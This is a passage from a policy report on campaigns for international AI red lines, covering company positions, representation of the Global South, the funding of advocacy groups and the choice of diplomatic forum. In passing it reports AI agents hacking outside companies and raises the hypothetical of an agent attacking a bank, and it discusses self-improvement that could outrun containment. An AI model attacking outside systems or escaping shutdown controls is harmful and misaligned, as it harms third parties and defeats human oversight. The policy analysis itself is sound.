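| Global Call, September 2025 | International agreement with enforcement | Prohibitions, no demand about pace | Left open |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), September 2026 | National laws, with criminal liability | Halt to the most dangerous capabilities | National licensing authorities |
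| Nobel laureates, December 2026 | Treaty | Freeze unless developers prove safety | Independent third party and an international agency |

By November at least one chief executive, Amodei, wanted binding rules, so his clearest remaining disagreement with the campaigners was over a pause. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, as answering that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. AI safety experts told the same outlet that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

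They have a point, because a waiting period only delays self-improvement. After 90 days a company could use the new model for research, train a stronger one and wait again. But a waiting period is easier to audit than the Global Call's example on self-improvement, which depends on human authorisation. An auditor with access to company records could compare the date training ended with the date the model first worked on its successor, and would not need to judge how much any human had really decided. Anthropic has begun a trial with a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the legal minimum Amodei proposed. Safety research is exempt, which leaves room for argument because much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful.

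Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors answer to a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is a private non-profit that a company can, for now, ask to leave. His November proposal would also let the government block models that testers found unsafe, which would supply some of that authority, but only in the United States. None of the executives proposed giving an international body the right to enter their laboratories.

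### Testimony against interest

People are usually more credible when they say something that hurts their own interests, and many signatories presumably own shares that would lose value if regulators stopped their employer's work. Company staff also know things that outsiders cannot. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, commented on the July letter that the pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what models can do. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the consequences of misuse.

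The July signatories risked little, however, because their letter contains no criticism of any company and no demand that would delay a product. The 2024 letter is better evidence of people speaking against their interest. Its signatories accused their employers of silencing them, and nearly half signed anonymously. More than a thousand people have now signed openly, which suggests that they feel safer, at least when management agrees with them. The July signatories did not ask for legal protection for colleagues who disagree with management.

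The letter does establish what its signatories believe about their own work. If the companies were exaggerating the prospect of automated research to impress investors, some of the people doing that research would have had good reason not to sign. About 96 per cent of employees at the three companies in Trask's tally had not signed, but many may never have seen the letter, so their silence is hard to interpret.

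### The regulatory-capture objection

Critics of the executives suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, for example, responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut out start-ups. He also complained that Amodei had proposed no checks on the regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his verdict, which gave the piece its title.

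The first complaint fits Anthropic's detailed proposals poorly. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would face no obligations until it was already large. The framework could still protect incumbents from a challenger just above the thresholds, which would have to publish risk reports every six months and hire an independent evaluator while trying to catch up.

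Another version is about relief from competition. Frontier companies spend enormous sums because their rivals do, and each would gain if they all slowed down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is individually sensible and everyone ends up worse off. A company that fears AI and one that wants more profit would both ask the government for permission to coordinate, so the request alone doesn't reveal a company's motive. Better evidence is what companies do when restraint is expensive or when a law that suits them is proposed.

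### What the companies did

The most awkward evidence for Anthropic is a bill that it drafted for Congress, which leaked in the autumn of 2026 and would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi argued that the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin added that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems. Anthropic had a reason to want such a bar, because in June the government had effectively taken two of its models off the market by placing them under export controls (Fortune, 2026).

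This looks like Anthropic seeking rules it finds acceptable, though the record is mixed. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes his objection that the plan would leave the country with neither state action nor "national policy as a backstop". A federal law that replaced state laws would have met that objection, so the 2026 draft does not contradict it. By the end of November he opposed broad pre-emption of state law and called his five principles a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He may have been responding to the criticism, or to the election, which made federal legislation more likely by giving Democrats control of the next Congress. But he had already called for binding tests in June, when Republicans held Congress and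 the White House wanted only voluntary reviews.

Calvin also criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and for telling Congress that incidents in which its models hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Department of War. He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Support for chip export controls, also on his list, is the easiest to explain that way because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

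Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that no law required. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. No other company publicly matched the delay at the time, and Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic had itself released two new frontier models earlier in November, as Actualno reported. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading little more than a week before, rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). This suggests investors did not regard the delay as ruinous, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

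OpenAI's restraint is harder to attribute to principle. It paused some training after its agents attacked another company, when continuing would have been difficult to defend. When it endorsed the staff letter, it described pacing as a future need, and it has supported voluntary arrangements as readily as binding ones. In June, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed Trump's order on voluntary model reviews, according to Fortune (2026). By August the administration was keeping the framework for those reviews secret, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

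Anthropic's record contains evidence of both sincerity and self-interest, and the two are compatible. An executive who fears self-improving AI will still prefer the version of a rule that his company can meet. Campaigners can therefore treat company signatures as good evidence that a danger is real, but poor evidence that a particular remedy is adequate. They can also test any executive who offers support by asking whether he would accept an inspector whom his company neither chooses nor pays.

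## How well the Global South is represented

The companies that build frontier models have executives and staff who can speak for them, but nobody can speak with similar authority for the countries that will mostly buy those models or suffer from their misuse. The campaigns say they act for humanity, and that claim is stronger if people from those countries have joined the campaigns and helped write their demands.

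The Global South usually means the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. China often counts itself among them, but it has its own frontier AI developers, so it makes sense to count its signatories separately.

### Counting the signatories

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists its supporting organisations without their countries, so a regional count has to rely on each organisation's name or known headquarters. The list had 100 organisations in July 2026, one of them appearing twice, and 22 are too obscure or too international to place. The figures for individuals cover 65 of the best-known people among more than 300 signatories, sorted by where they work or held office.

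| Region | Organisations | Well-known individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34 | 23 |
| North America | 20 | 26 |
| South and South-East Asia, without Singapore | 8 | 1 |
| Africa | 5 | 3 |
| Latin America | 3 | 3 |
| China | 4 | 4 |
| Israel, New Zealand, Singapore, Taiwan, Türkiye | 4 | 3 |
| Unclear | 22 | 2 |

Of the 78 organisations with a clear home, 16 are from the Global South, as are seven of the 63 individuals. The Southern regions in the table have roughly three-fifths of the world's population. Even if all 22 organisations without a clear home were Southern, more than half of the list would still come from Europe and North America.

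Three of the African organisations are Nigerian: Paradigm Initiative, Tech Hive Advisory and the Centre for Information Technology and Development. The others are Gambia Participates and the Africa Tech for Development Initiative. The Latin American organisations are C Minds in Mexico, the internet policy group LAPIN in Brazil and the journalism foundation Fundación Gabo in Colombia. India has three organisations on the list (Digital Futures Lab, Future Shift Labs and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law) and Nepal has two (the Center for Media Research and ChildSafeNet). The remaining three are the Bangladeshi radio network, the Manushya Foundation in Thailand and AI Safety Vietnam.

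The individuals include two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and a former Argentine minister, Gustavo Béliz. The Africans are Gbenga Sesan of Paradigm Initiative, Adetola Salau, who advises Nigeria's education minister, and Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Maria Ressa of the Philippines is the only one from developing Asia outside China. None of the 65 works in India or Brazil.

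Only one of the 16 Southern organisations, AI Safety Vietnam, has AI safety in its name. Most of the others work on digital rights, journalism, child protection or technology policy. They may have signed out of concern about surveillance or disinformation, which the call also mentions, rather than fear of losing control of AI.

The count may also mislead because the 65 are the most famous signatories and may not be typical of the rest. The list is incomplete too. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, announced in *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* that it had signed in 2025, but its name was missing from the list in July 2026.

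Fast Company South Africa (2025) described the signatories as "a sweeping coalition", but the organisers were a much narrower group, and none of the three organisations that led the call is based in the Global South. People from the South have had more influence through the workshops held since the launch, but the organisers had already chosen the demand and the deadline.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* looks even more Northern, judging by the mostly American signatories named in the Future of Life Institute's press release. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) presented the signatories as global, and many of the 70,000 or more people who eventually signed may well live in the South. But they signed a finished sentence on a website and had no say in its wording.

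### A moratorium for other reasons

On 29 September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. They write as a group, so it is hard to tell who drafted the text. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a London organisation that tracks companies' conduct, posted it as *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The next day the Centre ran its own opinion piece, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, so it probably did more than host the statement.

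Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) describes the signatories as IFEX members and other national, regional and international organisations and individuals from around the world. IFEX is a free-expression network with its office in Toronto, so even an appeal with Nigerian signatories seems to have depended partly on Northern organisations to circulate it. In 2025 Media Rights Agenda had signed a request for red lines that governments had yet to choose, and a year later it called for an immediate moratorium by companies.

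The signatories ask governments to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding agreement, and companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models. They ask investors to pause their financing, disclose their exposure and press the companies they own to comply. Few of the other campaigns have made demands of investors, who can act without waiting for a treaty.

The moratorium would last until five conditions held:

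- independent assessors certify models before release, including working means of containment and shutdown
- companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with criminal liability for executives
- governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment
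- strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance

The fourth condition could come from any of the scientists' statements, but the signatories' reasons are different. They mention the existential threat in one sentence, attributing it to experts, and then turn to harms they say are "already here": mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs, and the concentration of power and wealth. They base this on their own work in fields such as labour rights, gender justice and racial justice. Readers who doubt forecasts about loss of control will find it harder to dismiss evidence of fraud that has already happened.

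If researchers learned how to control advanced AI reliably, someone who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* out of fear of losing control could accept the development of superintelligence. The moratorium's signatories would still object until companies were held accountable for their effects on workers, rights and the environment.

However, the signatories' remedy only partly fits their reasons. Fraudsters and police forces mostly don't need newer models, and a halt to new development would leave them with the ones they have. The ban on sales would help more, but it could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Preventing much of what the signatories want to stop would require red lines on how AI is used, such as limits on surveillance, even if frontier development stopped.

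Rights groups have changed their position since the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In a statement on the AI Now Institute's website, civil society participants at the summit asked governments to prioritize well-established harms, such as algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets benefits. They were wary of the attention given to "frontier" risks. The 2026 signatories still listed those harms but directed their main demand at frontier models.

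### The Bridgetown summit

Southern governments have a forum for such concerns at the UN, which co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with Barbados on 23 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the summit was meant to narrow the gap between the growing risks and many countries' ability to respond, and to open discussion of António Guterres's proposal for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The organisers planned no negotiated text and kept military AI off the agenda. One roundtable was about access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

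The UN's technology envoy, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, illustrated the gap with figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, which handle events such as cyberattacks, and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classifies only about 25 countries as low-income, so at least three-quarters of them have no team. The comparison leaves out most of the South, including middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, and high-income Barbados itself. It also doesn't account for the size of the teams. But the disparity is so large that neither limitation changes the conclusion.

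A government without such experts would find it hard to enforce an AI red line. It could not determine whether a model sold in its market had crossed a behaviour red line, or whether an attack on its hospitals had come from an AI agent. It would have to rely on what the developer or the developer's government told it.

Guterres ended the summit by asking states to develop the framework within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its intended contents, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the hosts also asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls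 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

None of this is a red line. Gill said the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and the official summaries contain no prohibition. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the result a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for an AI capacity fund, but the hosts' declaration names no donors, and the newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres was about to leave office, and Mediafax reports that he will recommend the subject to his successor.

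The most concrete idea came from Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. Asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted her government to buy a company's models only if it got a "kill switch" to cut off access to them in an emergency. The Global Call's example red line on shutdown would forbid companies to build systems that people cannot turn off. Mottley would also give the customer a switch, and a small state could require one in a contract without waiting for a treaty.

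Her two demands cover different dangers. A switch would stop a system that Barbados had bought, but an agent attacking from servers abroad would not be part of any contract with Barbados. The bank would then have only the claim for compensation, which a court would have to be able to enforce against a foreign company.

### The argument about legitimacy

In July 2026, before the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, two coalitions of Southern groups issued a joint statement. The Global Digital Justice Forum describes itself as 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Global South Alliance has 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they wrote that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled more than 90 per cent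 of the data centre capacity used for AI. Lean (2026), writing from Penang for the Third World Network, reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the groups denounced an AI order that lacks legitimacy. The groups want a "South-led AI paradigm" that serves development, human rights and the environment.

The coalitions were criticising the whole AI order, of which the red-line campaigns are only a small part. But their criticism raises two objections that any campaign for global limits has to answer.

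One concern is that limits can preserve an existing advantage. The Global Call's organisers cite the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that rivals can cooperate. India has never joined that treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. A rule requiring licences for large training runs could have a similar effect if existing developers could easily afford to comply and newcomers could not.

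A red line in the strict sense is less open to this objection because it would bind the leaders first. If nobody were allowed to build self-improving systems, the companies closest to building them would give up the most, and everyone else could catch up to the line. The objection is stronger when limits are combined with chip restrictions, such as those Dario Amodei wants to keep for China, or with exclusion from world markets, which the Beijing scientists proposed in 2024 for countries that regulated too weakly. A poor country could then lose access to the technology because it could not afford regulators.

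The moratorium has a related difficulty because it would stop sales of frontier models everywhere, while many Southern governments want more access to AI. Mottley told the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Southern civil society and Southern governments may therefore want different things, and a campaign that recruits civil society groups cannot assume that their governments support it.

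The other objection is that Northern drafters ignore harms that people in the South already suffer. The Elders' March 2026 declaration, which Santos signed, lists peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment as three urgent areas. It has no separate heading for loss of control. The six domains that the Global Call's organisers drew from their workshops do not include human rights or mass surveillance.

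The two agendas could overlap on language. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that models perform considerably worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. They can also be less safe in these languages. If so, a model that refuses in English to help with a weapon or a fraud may comply when asked in Hausa, and a test only in English would miss this breach of the red line. Southern researchers would then be needed for the tests to work, regardless of fairness.

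Campaigners reply to both objections that catastrophic risks cross borders. Gill made the same point before the Bridgetown summit: companies develop models in a couple of places, "but the risk can travel anywhere". On this view, Southern states have more reason than most to want limits, because they would suffer from a disaster without having profited from the technology. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the Johannesburg-based civil society alliance CIVICUS, argues for the Global Call as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse. Cross-border risk is a good reason for Southern states to support a red line, but it does not show that they have had a fair part in writing one.

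Campaigners also need Southern votes. A majority in the UN General Assembly is 97 states, and Africa alone has 54, so the resolution the Global Call's organisers hoped for could not pass on Northern votes alone. Some Southern governments are already interested. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that South Africa and Kenya endorsed the leaders' call of September 2026. Others are new to the subject. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI.

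The need for their votes gives Southern governments something to bargain with, though not a share in the drafting. The Montreal Protocol, which the Global Call's organisers also cite as a precedent, is a useful model. Many developing countries hesitated to give up ozone-depleting chemicals until 1990, when richer members agreed to a fund that would pay their costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. The Global Call contains no such offer. The fund that Guterres proposed could serve the same purpose, but nobody has yet tied it to a prohibition.

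## Who pays for the campaigns

Most campaigns for AI red lines depend on a few private donors, several of whom made their fortunes in technology. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, has received by far the most money. Opponents say this funding shows that a handful of billionaires are behind the campaigns. In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands to several of its critics, partly to find out who was funding them.

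### One very large gift

ProPublica's database page *Future Of Life Institute* covers FLI's public tax returns from 2014 to 2024. FLI received about $13.5 million in its first seven years. Elon Musk provided seed money for its first grants to AI safety researchers, according to FLI's *Finances*, which does not give the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists a grant of $100,000 in March 2016. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

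In 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received $670.5 million, about 50 times as much as in all previous years combined. Almost all of it came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts his gift at $665.8 million. He gave cryptocurrency, and FLI never had that much to spend. It reported losses of $124 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022, nearly a third of what it had received.

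The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid $372.7 million in grants to other charities in 2022, according to its *2023 financial statement*, and its net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received 99 per cent of its 2025 income from one donor, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year, which list $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. FLI's website, by contrast, describes 2025 as a year of "limited fundraising", in which "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending.

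Both descriptions can be true if Lightcone holds part of Buterin's gift, which seems likely because FLI says part of the gift serves as an endowment. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in Kindora's database of grantmakers, reports that FLI set up Lightcone with a single grant of $162.6 million in 2025. FLI's audited grants that year came to only $26.7 million, so either the date or the amount must be wrong. FLI may have counted its income in the same two ways before. InfluenceWatch quotes FLI's figure for 2023 as $624,714, while FLI's tax return shows contributions of $4.9 million.

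FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025. Apart from grants, its largest expense was $5.8 million on marketing and communications, which helps explain how it could run petitions, polls and advertisements at the same time.

### The other organisers

American charities do not have to publish their donors' names, but grantmaking charities must list the organisations they give to. Databases such as Grantable and Kindora use those lists to identify a charity's funders, so they miss gifts from individuals and from most foreign donors.

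Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants for 2023 and 2024 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $9.2 million of that, all in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAIS had revenue of $10.2 million in 2024. The other grants that Grantable lists for the two years total less than $4 million, so at least $6 million of the 2024 revenue probably came from sources that the database does not cover.

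OpenAI's non-profit was one of the smaller donors, giving CAIS $333,333 in 2024, about 3 per cent of CAIS's revenue that year. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares in OpenAI worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

The Future Society, which helped to organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, had revenue of $3.4 million in 2024. Kindora's *Future Society Inc* lists five funders, led by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with $1.8 million. FLI gave $155,000, so it has helped to finance an organiser of the Global Call as well as running its own campaign. These figures need some caution, because Kindora's total of $4.5 million in grants is more than twice the sum of those it lists, and its programme expense ratio of 6,839 per cent is impossible.

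The Center for Human-Compatible AI, another of the Global Call's organisers, is part of the University of California and files no tax return of its own. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of its launch in 2016.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which started the Global Call, works on a much smaller scale. Its director, Segerie (2026), describes a team of seven. In late 2025, CeSIA sought $150,000 to $400,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, to turn the call into a diplomatic campaign in 2026. Its proposal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, had raised nothing there with 30 days left. CeSIA may have found the money elsewhere, but even the full $400,000 would have been less than a tenth of what FLI spent on marketing and communications in 2025.

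Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, became financially independent in 2025. Until then, Mines Action Canada, a founding member, managed its money. According to the campaign's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), most of its funding came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, and a private Japanese donor, United Peace International, paid for some outreach. The campaign passed on $232,280 in small grants to members in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the new association had an income of 1.2 million Swiss francs in its first five months and had spent less than half of it by the end of the year.

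| Organiser | Period | Income or grants | Largest known source | Its share | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2021 | $670.5m in contributions | Vitalik Buterin | About 99% | ProPublica; InfluenceWatch |
| FLI | 2025 | $45.4m in income | Lightcone Foundation | 99% | Future of Life Institute |
| CAIS | 2023–24 | $13.0m in listed grants | Good Ventures | About 71% | Grantable |
| The Future Society | Not stated | $2.1m in listed grants | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | About 84% | Kindora |
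| Stop Killer Robots | August–December 2025 | CHF 1.2m in income | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation | More than half | Stop Killer Robots |

The shares for CAIS and The Future Society are probably too high, because gifts missing from the databases would make the total larger.

### The charge of a billionaire network

In the Politico article *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, Bordelon (2024) described FLI as "building a network to fixate governments on the AI apocalypse". He had earlier described a similar network around Open Philanthropy, whose grants helped pay the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices. Critics of that programme feared that warnings about distant risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules constraining technology companies.

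The industry makes almost the opposite complaint, and the two cannot both be right about what the money is for. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes a political action committee, a body that raises money to influence elections, warning of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

The critics are right that the money is concentrated and that the organisations overlap, but this does not show that donors decide what the campaigns demand. FLI says that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build human-level AI, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those it refuses. FLI also points to the more than 1,800 donations it has received since it was founded, but that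 number is weak evidence of independence when a single donor provides 99 per cent of a year's income. Its tax filings and accounts do not contradict what it says about Buterin, but they would not record private conversations.

FLI's rule covers AI companies but not the people who invest in them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has donated to FLI and sits on its five-member board. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, in which Moskovitz took part. FLI says that Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Musk supported FLI before he had an AI company of his own. He had just founded xAI when he signed FLI's 2023 pause letter, and a pause would have given his company time to catch up. This doesn't show that FLI wrote the letter for him, but critics can point to the coincidence.

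A donor can also influence a movement just by choosing which groups to support. FLI was already concerned about extinction when Buterin gave it money, and his gift allowed a group of about two dozen employees to finance much of its field. Organisations with other priorities, such as most of the Southern groups that signed the Global Call, had no comparable donor. Charli Carpenter found that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes become campaigns, and money on this scale can make a new organisation one of them.

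### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI sought information about funding through the courts. In August 2025 it served two subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence, on the AI policy group Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). At least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included FLI and the campaign group Ekō, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

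The subpoenas were part of Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were backing its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the process routine and said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case.

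Recipients thought the demands went far beyond the lawsuit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin and others said OpenAI had asked for private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. OpenAI replied that it had not opposed the bill and had only proposed ways to make it consistent with other standards. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, reported a nearly identical subpoena.

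The accusation about Musk looks weak for most recipients. Two of them, Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), denied any ties to Musk or Meta, and The Decoder called the suspected connection to Musk unsubstantiated. Johnston said his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. FLI did receive seed money from Musk, but it discloses this on its website, so OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find out.

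OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to ask whether Musk, a rival, was helping to finance opposition in a case he had brought. But a request limited to payments from him would have answered that question, and a demand for communications about a state bill does not seem necessary. The demands also burdened their recipients, whatever their purpose. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's claim that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of press coverage of its subpoena. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes Calvin calling the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life".

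Such demands could also make funding less transparent, because donors who expect a company's lawyers to ask about every gift have a reason to give through an intermediary that keeps their names private.

Companies' donations deserve the same attention. In 2025 OpenAI's foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American non-profits, for purposes such as AI literacy and job training. That is nearly as much as FLI spent that year. Recipients remain free to criticise OpenAI, but a reader could reasonably ask whether they do.

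### Government money

The landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear campaigns drew funding from governments such as Norway and from church and aid groups. Unlike a billionaire, a government donor can also offer conference halls, diplomats and a vote. But it has foreign policy interests, and its priorities can change after an election.

Norway, a NATO member, hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013. After a change of government, it stayed out of the 2017 negotiations on the ban treaty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons had lost an official supporter, but it kept pressing for the treaty.

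Stop Killer Robots names no government among its donors in its reports for 2024 and 2025. But it works closely with Austria, which hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. The campaign helped persuade governments to attend, and 144 states did. It also held its own forum beside the conference. In 2025 it publicly called the wording of the General Assembly resolution sponsored by Austria too modest, although the partnership could have made it reluctant to criticise Austrian diplomats.

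Segerie, CeSIA's director, describes ML4Good, an AI safety training programme he founded, as funded by the European Commission. He has also served as an official evaluator for the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Those roles give him access to officials who write and enforce AI rules. They might also make it awkward for CeSIA to criticise the Commission for weak enforcement.

FLI avoids this problem by refusing government money, but that leaves it more dependent on private wealth. Campaigns that rely on churches, aid groups and small donors avoid both kinds of pressure but must spend more time raising money. Stop Killer Robots made finding a wider range of donors its priority for 2025, and late that year it began raising money from its newsletter readers.

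### Testing a campaign's independence

A campaign with good disclosure names its main donors and says how much they gave. FLI does fairly well because it publishes audited accounts, although only the notes at the back show that Lightcone is its main source of income. Grants from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation are harder to trace because it manages funds for other donors and makes the grants in its own name. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation is also an intermediary, so naming it does not reveal whose money Stop Killer Robots receives.

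Donor concentration figures can mislead because they don't show whether an organisation could carry on without its largest donor. CAIS had a substantial income in 2024 without any recorded grant from Good Ventures, which suggests that it could. FLI depends almost completely on one foundation, but the foundation is unlikely to threaten its funding because FLI's executive director helps to govern the foundation. This protects FLI from outside pressure, but it also means that no outside donor can discipline FLI by withholding money. Nine member organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, oversee strategy and finance at Stop Killer Robots, so a donor who wanted to change its demands would have to persuade groups that have their own incomes.

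The most informative evidence of a group's independence from its donors is a position that would cost a donor money. FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop work that Musk's company and Anthropic are trying to do, which would hurt Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. In 2024, the year OpenAI's non-profit gave CAIS money, CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI publicly opposed. The 2023 extinction statement is weak evidence of independence from AI companies because it contained no demands on them.

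Nobody can apply this last test to money from an unnamed donor. If a community foundation passes on $1.8 million without naming the donor, readers cannot know which positions go against the donor's interest.

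## Choosing a forum: the United Nations, summits or talks between Washington and Beijing

Only governments can adopt a red line, so campaigners have to decide in which forum to ask them. The roadmap in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* FAQ proposed working in several forums at once, with a step for most of the large diplomatic events of 2026, though most of those events were over by early December.

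### What happened to the roadmap

The organisers hoped willing countries would put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. They suggested starting with countries in the Hiroshima process, a 2023 G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, named AI safety as a priority that February, and the campaign held a workshop at a G7-labelled conference in Paris. None of the three groups is known to have endorsed red lines. The G20's leaders were still due to meet in Miami in mid-December, but the host, the United States, had spent the year opposing international rules on AI.

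The organisers wanted the India AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, to produce the first endorsement. They hoped states would turn the thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul into common limits and write them into regulation and government purchasing. This did not happen. The organisers' own list of progress since the launch includes their workshop in Delhi but no endorsement by the summit, and CeSIA ran a headline that month about "zero constraints". The summit had also become a poor place to make the request, because its agenda had moved from danger towards investment and development. Its name had changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

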